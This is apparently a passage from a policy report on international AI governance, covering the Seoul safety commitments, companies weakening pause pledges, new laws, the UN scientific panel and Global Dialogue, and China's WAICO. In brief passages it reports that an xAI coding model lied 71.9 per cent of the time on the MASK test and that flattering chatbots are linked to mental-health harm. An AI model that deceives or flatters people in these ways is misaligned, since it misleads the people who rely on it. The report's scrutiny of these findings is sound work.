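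xAI is an extreme case. Its first draft, in February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders, and a more complete version came six months late, as Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, recounts for the Midas Project. The deadline got xAI to publish something, but not the thing it had promised.

### The promise to stop

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), a panel of seven reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter, concluded that summer that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or removed such commitments. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI, and it chose reviewers who share many of its concerns.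 But Anthropic's change is not in dispute, because people at the company have explained it.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "enormous" pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. If crossing a threshold means a ruinous delay, the company's testers have a strong reason to find that the model has not crossed it. This pressure is a good argument against letting a company judge whether its own models have crossed a threshold, but a much weaker argument against having thresholds, since an outside tester would not face the same pressure.

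Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave a simpler reason. He said the company could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". The Seoul commitments were supposed to solve this problem by having sixteen companies make the same promise at the same time, so that none would be alone in keeping it. They failed to do so, evidently because no company could rely on the others. Some signatories never published a framework, the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed, and there was no penalty for breaking the promise.

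It is harder to say whether Anthropic broke the Seoul commitments. The text allows companies' "approaches" to evolve if they explain why, and Anthropic did explain. But removing a promise to stop is hard to describe as a change of approach.

Other disputes have been about how to interpret a company's framework. xAI's August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later the company released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time, and said the rule did not apply to models designed for coding. In February 2026 OpenAI released a model that it rated "High" for cybersecurity. Critics said this rating required safeguards against the model acting on its own aims, and OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. No independent body could settle either dispute before the companies released the models.

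Outsiders could show that xAI had broken its promise only because it had published a number. They can rarely show that a company has broken a promise to keep risks "acceptable", so public tracking may have the unintended effect of giving companies a reason to be vague.

### Do the new laws continue the commitments or replace them?

When the companies signed, several people expected laws to follow. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI researcher, said the pledge would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought it would help lay the foundation for national rules.

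California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires companies to publish and follow frameworks. In the EU, companies can sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

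For the companies they cover, these rules have largely replaced the promise to publish. They continue the Seoul approach in that each company still writes the document it has to obey. Gallagher describes how Anthropic published a separate, thinner framework to satisfy SB 53 just before the law took effect. This framework defined levels of risk but attached no binding safeguards to them. The more detailed voluntary policy stayed outside the law, so two months later Anthropic could remove the pause from it without breaking any legal duty.

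The policy analyst Dean Ball has defended this flexibility, arguing that the technology is changing too fast for legislators to know what the best rules are. Gallagher accepts that legislators should not write technical standards but wants an independent body to do it, as happens in accounting. Ball's point is a fair reason not to fix a particular test in law, but it is not a reason to let the company that benefits from a release choose the test.

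The laws also leave gaps that the Seoul text did not. SB 53 applies only to large developers. The EU code requires signatories to show their frameworks to officials but not to the public, so Mistral, which signed it, could comply with the code without having kept its Seoul promise. In March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks. If Congress followed that recommendation, American companies' safety frameworks would again be voluntary at home.

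### The safety institutes and their network

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. These government bodies employ technical staff to test advanced models, usually with the developers' agreement. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the annex to the leaders' declaration, governments affirmed the importance of working together on AI safety science. The network of institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco six months later, and its members have since run joint tests to see whether they get the same results from the same model.

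The British and American institutes and the international network have all since dropped the word "safety" from their names. Three days after the Paris summit closed, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, put more emphasis on crime and national security, and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the main point of contact for industry. That December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

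The change in Britain was smaller than it sounds, because its institute had always spent much of its time on weapons and hacking, and it still studies whether people could lose control of AI systems. The American change was larger. The centre's new tasks included assessing foreign AI systems and opposing foreign rules that the government considered burdensome, though it also kept testing for cyber and biological risks. Neither renaming should count as a broken promise, because governments had promised in Seoul to cooperate on the science and mostly did.

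Outsiders may find it harder to learn what governments do with such tests. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that in August 2026 the White House, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others reviewed a framework for evaluating AI models, which the White House did not plan to publish.

The British institute also organised a meeting before the Paris summit on how companies could carry out their commitments (AISI, *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*). Participants were to discuss who should set thresholds and whether these should depend only on what a model can do. Those questions were still open when the frameworks were due, which partly explains why so many thresholds were vague.

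### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley, governments agreed to support a report led by Bengio on the state of the science. An interim version came out in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* notes. The first full edition followed in January 2025, before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, before New Delhi. Bengio's team also published two shorter updates in late 2025, because AI was changing too fast for a yearly report to keep up.

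Independent researchers write the report, advised by a panel of experts nominated by about 30 governments and several international organisations. Governments do not approve the text, unlike the summaries of the UN's climate panel, which they approve line by line. This probably helped the researchers finish on time, but it also means a government can welcome the report without accepting anything in it.

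Britain commissioned the report, and its AI Security Institute has provided the secretariat for both full editions. The project has continued through a change of British government and three changes of summit host, but it still depends heavily on support from Britain. Since 2026 the UN has also had its own scientific panel on AI.

The report covers the Seoul commitments. According to Gallagher, its 2026 edition found that twelve companies had published or updated frameworks in 2025, but that it was still uncertain how effective these frameworks were.

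### The next summit as a deadline

The summit series has no secretariat to remind anyone of their promises, but each of the early summits gave people a date to work towards.

| Task | Who had to do it | Due by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines of company safety policies | Six companies | Bletchley Park, 2023 | All six published |
| Scientific report | Bengio's team, with a British secretariat | Seoul (interim) and Paris (full) | Both on time |
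| Company safety frameworks | Sixteen companies, each for itself | Paris, 2025 | Six in full, four in part, six not |
| Shared thresholds for severe risks | 27 countries and the EU together | Paris, 2025 | Not in the Paris statement |

Velasco and colleagues argued in January 2025 that this rhythm kept governments and companies accountable, and gave the Seoul commitments as an example. They wrote before the deadline passed, so they could not know how many companies would miss it. But some evidence supports their view. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations joined the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit began. Ministers and company heads were going to meet again with journalists present, and they wanted progress to report.

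The shared thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul were due at the same time as the companies' frameworks, but the governments produced no visible result. France, the next host, had other priorities, and it could drop the subject with little consequence because no single government was responsible for the work and no watchdog was tracking progress. Each company, by contrast, had to produce a document in its own name.

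Governments could also have used the Paris summit to ask the ten companies that had fallen short when they would finish, but they did not do so in their statement. A summit deadline puts pressure on companies only if the next host wants to enforce it.

The projects that survived had someone to look after them between summits, usually Britain. Its institute held the conference on frameworks and ran the report's secretariat, and its government kept the official list of signatories. The series therefore had something like a part-time secretariat in London, though there was no agreement that Britain should provide one. In July 2026 Velasco and colleagues wrote that the series still relied on agendas set by the host and an improvised secretariat, and that this limited its long-term effect.

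### Who keeps count now?

Leaders have also obtained new promises outside the summit series. In September 2026 six companies signed a White House plan on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). On 9 November ten companies and six countries agreed to the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by Macron. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but set no shared limits on risk, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. In December several companies accepted ten principles that followed a meeting with King Charles (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

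Anthropic and OpenAI signed all three. Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. Mistral signed it while still on METR's list of companies that had not published the framework they promised in Seoul, so a company can evidently sign a new pledge without accounting for an earlier one.

After the New Delhi summit, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that technology companies founded in 2016, promised in *Building Momentum* to track past and future summit commitments and to say "exactly where we stand on implementation". In July 2026 it announced a Global AI Progress Hub, which "will begin to track" actions arising from summits, and a yearly report to assess the results (Partnership on AI, 2026). The hub is due to open to the public in spring 2027, shortly before the Geneva summit and about three years after the Seoul summit.

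The hub will rely on organisations to document their own actions. Partnership on AI's *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026) describes the yearly report as the independent check on whether those actions have real results. That check will be essential because several of the companies whose promises most need tracking are also Partnership on AI partners.

Even an excellent tracker would mostly count actions. The number of companies with a published framework rose from three to twelve between the Seoul summit in May 2024 and December 2025, but within months Anthropic had given up its promise to pause. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their scores, which measure whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process works. A company could set its thresholds too high to catch anything dangerous and still score well.

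Better evidence that a framework had reduced risk would be a case where a company delayed, restricted or abandoned a model because of the framework, at some cost to itself. Companies hold most of this information, so outsiders would need access to their internal decisions to check it.

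## What has the UN set up for AI, and how permanent is it?

The UN's two new AI bodies are a panel of 40 experts who report every year and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Unlike the AI summits, both have written mandates from the General Assembly. They began work in 2026. Neither can make rules or inspect a company, and governments may decide in 2027 or 2028 whether to keep them.

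### From a compact to a resolution

An advisory body appointed by Secretary-General António Guterres in 2023 proposed a scientific panel, as Minkara of the UN's Washington information centre notes. Governments took up the idea on 22 September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy. They agreed to create the panel and a dialogue, but put off deciding who would sit on the panel, how often the dialogue would meet and what either could produce.

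Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on those questions, and the Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025. At the same meeting, the United States cast the only vote against a text on another subject, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The US delegation was therefore willing to oppose a text alone that day, but it did not do so with the AI resolution.

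The limits on the two bodies come from the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

| | Scientific panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | Discuss international cooperation and share experience |
| Who takes part | 40 experts in a personal capacity, at most two from any one country or employer, and no UN staff | Governments and "all relevant stakeholders" |
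| Output | One "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus short papers on single themes | A summary written by two co-chairs |
| Time | Members serve for three years | Up to two days a year, alongside another UN meeting |
| Excluded subject | Military AI | Military AI |
| Money | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions |

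Neither body has its own budget. The General Assembly asked for secretariat support "within existing resources", and four months later governments cut the UN's budget. Four parts of the UN system share the Dialogue's secretariat: Guterres's office, ITU, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The Internet Governance Forum (IGF), by contrast, has a trust fund and a few dedicated staff.

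The first Dialogue opened 652 days after governments adopted the Compact, more than three times as long as Brazil took from announcing NETmundial to finishing it. Governments spent much of that time agreeing on who would take part and under what rules. Brazil and its partners had saved that time by settling these questions themselves, whereas no single host wrote the rules for the UN's bodies.

### Choosing the 40 members

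More than 2,600 people applied through an open call. Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their independence. Guterres then recommended 40 of them. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so a government that objected to one candidate could only vote against all 40 or put its objection on record.

The General Assembly voted on appointing the AI panel in February 2026 because the United States asked for a vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 members did not vote. Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*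 (2026).

The American delegate objected to the whole project. She called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" AI. The complaint about regulation is hard to reconcile with the resolution, which gives the panel no power to regulate. The complaint about overreach concerns the UN's purpose, and a government can hold that view consistently, although the United States had let the resolution pass six months earlier.

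Ukraine supported the panel but withheld its support from one member, an expert whom Russia had nominated. Its delegate said that the expert reportedly helped to manage a large state-owned bank and had close links with other Russian institutions.

Other governments used the meeting to tell the panel how to work. China wanted it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Britain urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

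The vote gives the panel broader political support than the International AI Safety Report, for which about 30 governments nominated advisers. But as with that report, the findings do not need government approval.

### A report without recommendations

The resolution required one of the panel's two co-chairs to come from a developed country and the other from a developing country. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The panel released the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July, less than five months after its members' terms began.

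The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to its effects on jobs, security, democracy and children. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution commentary (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), highlights several of its findings. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 per cent. The length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. The panel also documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe harm to mental health.

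The panel's central argument is that policymakers need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. The co-chairs still declined to recommend any policy, arguing that recommendations would politicise the panel's job of supplying evidence.

The panel had little choice but to avoid recommendations, since the Assembly had asked for a "non-prescriptive" report. One advantage of this restriction is that governments can't use their dislike of a policy as an excuse to reject the science. It also left the advice to Guterres, who told governments "do not wait" at the launch, as UN News (2026) reported. The panel will find it harder to avoid recommendations in its next short papers. One of them is to examine how well different ways of governing AI work, and a finding that one approach works much better than another would be close to a recommendation.

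A week after the launch, Tucker, Dignum and three co-authors questioned the panel's independence in the online magazine Tech Policy Press. Their article, which Tanner and colleagues list among their sources, is titled *The UN scientific panel on AI's preliminary report does not establish its independence*.

Members must serve in a personal capacity, keep their disclosures up to date and not be UN employees, but these rules alone do not settle how independent they are. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) goes further than the rules and describes members as independent of any government, company or institution. But Minkara writes that they come from academia, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. "Independent of any government" is too strong a description of someone on a government's payroll, though a person employed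 by a ministry or a company can still judge evidence honestly.

Oddly, the resolution requires voluntary contributions to the panel to be public, but not members' conflicts of interest. Members only have to disclose these conflicts in their nominations and keep the disclosures current. Publishing the disclosures, along with the procedures that Britain asked for, would answer much of the criticism with little effort. Still, there is no sign in the vote, the open call or the disclosures that a government or company controls the panel.

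### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue met at the Palexpo centre in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, co-chaired it. They received more than 1,500 written submissions during six months of consultations beforehand.

ITU reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to gain the skills, computing power and institutions they need to use and govern AI. Most other groups ranked safety first. The priorities of the AI summits changed in a similar way between Bletchley Park and New Delhi. Most UN members have no leading AI company, and countries that cannot afford the chips have good reason to ask for help with that first.

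However, many of the people who wanted safety first were probably from developing countries, so the split was not simply between poor countries and rich ones. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, note that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent the largest share. A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the items were, and a government that put capacity-building first may have considered safety almost as important.

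More than 500 submissions, about a third of the total, asked for the process to continue. On that basis, ITU describes continuation as an area of consensus, but a third shows plenty of interest rather than a consensus.

Published attendance figures for the Global Dialogue range from 2,200 to more than 4,000. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, the co-chairs' official summary gives more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. Tammsaar told journalists on the first morning that there were more than 4,000, which may have been the number registered. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives the figure of 2,200 and also attributes it to the co-chairs.

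By the official count, 163 countries attended, about 30 fewer than the 193 member states that Tanner and colleagues say were there. That is still far more than the 97 countries at NETmundial or the 90 that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration.

The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. Aneja and Gupta's reference to the "absence" of the United States is therefore not quite right, but sending an adviser to a meeting with more than 60 ministers is a fairly clear signal. The American government does accept some international texts on AI. It endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in the same month that it voted against the panel, and in June it signed a statement on AI and growth with 34 other countries at a meeting in Washington. It seems to object to the UN doing the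 work, and to anything that might lead to regulation.

### What came out of Geneva?

López had raised expectations beforehand. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* describes the process as aiming at "tangible outcomes". In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) had proposed that the Dialogue work towards a practical roadmap.

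On the opening day, a journalist asked whether anything concrete would come of the meeting. According to the briefing transcript, the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, López named the co-chairs' summary and the AI Partnership Hub, a voluntary platform where governments and organisations list projects they are already running. Guterres was also about to propose a global fund for AI. Annalena Baerbock, then President of the General Assembly, said the fund would be set up before the next Dialogue but could not say how much money it would hold.

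The summary appeared weeks later. At the end of July, five civil society coalitions were still suggesting what to include, in Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They wanted the summary to list uses of AI that governments should ban or suspend, including mass surveillance by face or fingerprint and uses that make chemical or biological weapons easier to build.

The co-chairs instead found four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

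- AI holds great promise for development if people weigh the opportunities against the risks.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit, so poorer ones need investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to work on it together.

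Hardly any government would dispute the first three, and the fourth is partly an argument for the UN's own role. None is about the safety of the most advanced systems, even though most groups other than governments had ranked safety first and one of the meeting's four themes was "safe, secure and trustworthy AI". Like any chairs' summary, this one does not commit governments to anything.

This is a thin result for anyone who hoped for tangible outcomes, but the Assembly's resolution called for a platform for discussion, and the meeting provided one, with a summary by its co-chairs. It was a mistake to promise more than a two-day meeting without negotiating powers could deliver. At a Brookings discussion later in July, several participants still took a fairly positive view of the meeting. More than one thought Geneva had given governments in the Global South their first real opportunity to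 shape AI governance, while others found the talk abstract.

Aneja and Gupta criticise the Dialogue more harshly. They argue that another place to discuss AI's harms adds little, because researchers and campaigners have already documented many of them thoroughly, and that the UN lacks the authority to secure enforceable commitments. They want the Dialogue to move towards compulsory disclosure by AI companies and enforceable red lines. They are right about the lack of authority, but their remedy would need a treaty or national laws, since even a unanimous General Assembly resolution does not bind a company. They also complain that war and domestic surveillance were largely missing from the Dialogue, whose mandate explains only the omission of war.

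The five coalitions complained, more modestly, that governments and other participants had few chances to speak directly to each other, and that women and Indigenous peoples were poorly represented. NETmundial had dealt with the first problem in 2014 by using four microphones and a timer. The coalitions also asked the secretariat to confirm speakers explicitly and to give two weeks' notice of changes to a panel, which suggests that it had not always done so.

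### Does the Dialogue meet only once more?

Tanner and colleagues report that anonymous participants in the Brookings discussion saw an imbalance because the panel has a three-year remit, while the Dialogue is "currently mandated to convene only once more", in New York in May 2027.

In paragraph 5 of its resolution, the UN General Assembly decided to convene the Global Dialogue on AI Governance "annually", alternating between Geneva and New York, and gave no final year. Paragraph 6 sets locations only for 2026 and 2027, but the word "initially" implies that more meetings will follow.

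The participants still had a point, because nothing after May 2027 is certain. Under paragraph 12, the continuation of both bodies' terms of reference "may be considered and decided upon" when the Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact at its eighty-second session, which runs from September 2027 to September 2028. The New York meeting in May 2027 falls in the previous session, although Tanner and colleagues say it coincides with the review. The second Dialogue will therefore end before governments decide whether to hold a third, which would be Geneva's turn to host in 2028.

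Paragraph 12 also covers the panel, so the imbalance is smaller than it looks. The three years are the length of the members' terms, which end on 11 February 2029. If the Assembly closed the panel at the review, the members would still have months left in their terms.

The word "may" leaves it unclear what happens if the review ends without a decision. Supporters can argue that the annual meetings continue because nobody has cancelled them, while opponents can argue that the mandate has lapsed because its continuation was up for decision. The IGF's early mandates avoided this problem because they had fixed end dates.

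The General Assembly seems unlikely to end either body formally. It can renew both by majority, and the vote of 117 to two suggests that the majority exists. A more realistic danger is that they continue for years in name only, short of money and attention. They depend on existing resources in a shrinking UN. The United States, which has three-quarters of the biggest AI supercomputers, regards them as overreach, and Guterres, their most prominent supporter, leaves office at the end of 2026.

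The Dialogue can fairly be described as a standing forum that is still being tried out. The United Nations calls it a "universal home" for cooperation on AI governance, but the same page lists no session after New York. The Dialogue's future is more secure than that of the AI summits but much less secure than that of the IGF, which is now permanent.

The trial includes a task the IGF has never had. Under paragraph 8, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will hold consultations among governments to agree "common understandings" on the priorities for governing AI internationally, which will feed into the review. Companies, researchers and campaigners may contribute, but only governments will decide what is agreed. If the consultations succeed, the Dialogue will have led to an agreed text within about two years of its first meeting.

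It may well fail. The participants at Brookings doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in autumn 2026 unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond when a freely downloadable model causes an incident. The same obstacle will remain in 2027. Governments could also agree on understandings as general as the four areas from Geneva, which would be easy to adopt but of little use.

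### An office or an inspectorate?

Guterres's advisory body wanted more than governments accepted. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, published days before the Compact, made seven recommendations. Besides the panel and a dialogue, it proposed an exchange for technical standards, a network for training, a global fund, a framework for sharing data and an AI office in the UN Secretariat.

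The office would have been small and would have reported to the Secretary-General. It would have supported the other new bodies and tried to stop UN agencies from duplicating each other's work, but would have had no power over companies or governments. The main objection is that several UN agencies already work on AI, so a new office could easily add to the coordination problem. Governments left it out of the Compact.

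Part of the idea has come about anyway. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies now coordinates the UN's work on AI governance, according to the ITU release. But the Office also handles other digital subjects and shares the Dialogue's secretariat with three other organisations, so the Dialogue, unlike the IGF, has no dedicated secretariat of its own.

A far more ambitious proposal is an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably need something similar for AI far more capable than people. An international authority would inspect systems above some threshold of capability or computing power, require audits, test them against safety standards and restrict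 their use. Guterres said the following month that he favoured the idea, but that only member states could create such an agency.

The usual objection is that AI is harder to inspect than uranium. An inspector can weigh nuclear material and seal a container, but anyone with a copy of a model's files can run it somewhere else. Supporters answer that training the most powerful models takes huge data centres full of specialised chips, which are expensive, hard to hide and possible to count. According to the panel, two countries hold about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest machines, so inspectors could cover most of it without visiting all 193 UN member states.

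But that concentration also means the agency would be of little use without both the United States and China. The American government has objected to a panel that only writes reports, so it seems very unlikely to admit foreign inspectors to the data centres of its leading companies. The advisory body did not recommend an agency in 2024, but it thought governments might need an institution with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious.

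The nuclear agency also shows how long such institutions take to develop. Dwight Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, and it began work in 1957. Its inspectors gained the right to check all of a country's declared nuclear material only under a treaty that came into force in 1970. The agency can report violations to the Security Council but still cannot punish them, and North Korea expelled its inspectors. Supporters can fairly say this is still much more than any AI body can do.

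### China's organisation outside the UN

China has moved faster. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, or WAICO. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, nine days after the Geneva Dialogue closed, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Eight more signed at the end of the month, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

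WAICO is an intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. It operates outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). A council of members will make decisions and a secretariat will carry them out. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, written for European standards bodies, lists three priorities: building members' capacity through training and joint research, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work, including the Global Digital Compact. None of these involves inspecting laboratories or limiting what companies may build.

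This is formally the most permanent of the new bodies, because a treaty-based organisation does not need the General Assembly to renew it. It is not yet fully running, though. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first of the founding members, now 38, to ratify it.

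The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, as well as Brazil, which convened NETmundial, and Kenya, which is about to host the IGF. Participants at Brookings said that few African countries had joined, but ten of the first 29 to join were African, according to SESEC's list. The participants were right that no major Western country had joined.

Guterres attended the signing and, according to Xinhua, called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi Jinping launched in 2023. Xinhua is China's state news agency and had a strong incentive to quote his most favourable words. But he had spent the previous week in Geneva arguing that every country needs a seat at the table, and WAICO, which offers seats mainly to developing countries, fits part of that argument.

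The main objection to WAICO is that China would dominate it. China proposed WAICO, hosts it and has far more advanced AI than any other member, so SESEC asks whether members will end up adopting Chinese-led standards by default. *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, from CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, suggests that WAICO may help China more by building a standing group of countries that support its positions at the UN than by writing rules. If so, it could matter a good deal in the 2027 talks on common understandings, where votes and allies count for more than computing power.

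The participants at Brookings were more dismissive, describing WAICO as for show and without clear commitments. They thought China had so far helped other countries more by releasing models that anyone can download than through diplomacy. That may change once the council meets, and a government that cannot get or afford American models may see a training course and a free Chinese model as enough reason to join.

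Some participants also worried that WAICO and Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals for AI, would divide the world into two camps. But not all members see a need to choose between the two groups. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later.

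## Could summits and UN forums divide the work between them?

The usual case for letting summits write the texts is that they are faster.

| Process | Decision | Result | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| NETmundial | Rousseff announced it on 9 October 2013 | Statement, 24 April 2014 | 197 |
| Bletchley Park | Sunak announced it on 7 June 2023 | Declaration, 1 November 2023 | 147 |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024 | First session, 6 July 2026 | 652 |

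These numbers measure different things, because Brazil and Britain each produced a text while the UN was building an institution. Governments took 338 days to agree the rules for the Dialogue and the scientific panel, and the Dialogue met 314 days later. The UN should have to do that work only once, whereas each new summit host has to settle the guest list, agenda and drafting again.

The second Dialogue allows a fairer comparison with NETmundial. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the President of the General Assembly appointed its co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, on 16 October 2026. The meeting opens in New York on 3 May 2027, which gives them 199 days, two more than NETmundial's organisers had. The co-chairs are supposed to seek "common understandings" among governments. If they fail, the UN can no longer attribute the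 failure to the time it takes to set up a new body.

### Why governments use so many forums

In 2013 the political scientists Felicity Vabulas and Duncan Snidal described what they called informal intergovernmental organisations, in which a known group of states meets regularly for a shared purpose, without a treaty or an independent secretariat. The G20, a group of large economies, is an example. Governments choose this form when they want speed, flexibility and control over information, particularly in a crisis. They prefer a formal organisation when they want to hold one another to promises, or when permanent staff can do routine work more cheaply over many years. The AI summits are looser than the G20 because they have no fixed membership.

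Summits could deal with new problems, and formal bodies could take over once the work becomes routine. But AI may change too quickly for much of the work to become routine.

Julia Morse and Robert Keohane offered a less charitable explanation in 2014, arguing that governments dissatisfied with one institution will turn to another that suits them better or create a rival. Cuba tried to switch institutions when it asked for NETmundial's discussion to move to the UN. China's new AI organisation in Shanghai looks more like a rival, although its founders say it supports the UN. If Morse and Keohane are right, a neat division of labour may not last, because a government that dislikes being monitored in one forum can always say that the subject belongs in another.

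Having many forums also places a heavier burden on poorer states. Velasco, in *The AI Summit Series*, lists six other yearly meetings that compete for the same senior people, including the G7, the G20 and AI for Good, and notes that nobody can attend them all. A large foreign ministry can send different teams, but a small one may have a single official for all digital subjects. Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs argued in 2007 that having many separate forums also favours powerful states because weaker states find it harder to form lasting alliances across them. Organisers save some journeys by holding meetings side by side, but the 2027 Dialogue and the Geneva summit are still seven weeks apart and on different continents.

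### A summit writes and a UN forum monitors

Velasco wanted the summits to feed into UN processes, and Velasco and colleagues described them as an "agile complement" to the Dialogue. Neither proposal asks the UN to check promises. Brown and colleagues came closer when they suggested that NETmundial's roadmap be reviewed at the IGF.

Dividing the work is appealing because summits are good at getting commitments signed but bad at following up on them, while a standing forum will at least meet again. But neither the IGF nor the Dialogue, which Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* describes as a discussion forum, has a mandate to investigate a company or rule that a government has broken a commitment.

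Either could still invite signatories to report in public. Governments already do this through the UN's voluntary national reviews on the Sustainable Development Goals. These reports tend to be flattering, since each government writes its own. Even so, a one-hour session in which each of the sixteen Seoul companies had to report the status of its safety framework would have been more than governments did in Paris.

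Consent is another problem, because more than half of the UN's members have not endorsed the New Delhi Declaration and might reasonably ask why they should supervise a text they had no part in. The United States would probably object to any UN supervision. The scientific panel could avoid some of these objections by studying practices instead of signatories. For example, a finding that a common type of safety test misses dangerous abilities would be useful to everyone and would not require the panel to accuse anybody. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests that the co-chairs use the panel's work as a "trusted scientific compass" for the New York meeting.

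The best example of this arrangement working is in finance. At the London summit of April 2009, G20 leaders agreed on tighter financial regulation and turned a loose group of regulators into the Financial Stability Board, which has a small staff in Basel. The board reports on which members have carried out the agreed reforms. But its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators, which, unlike UN ambassadors and IGF workshop organisers, can put the reforms into effect at home.

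### Britain's plan for a "Manchester Compact"

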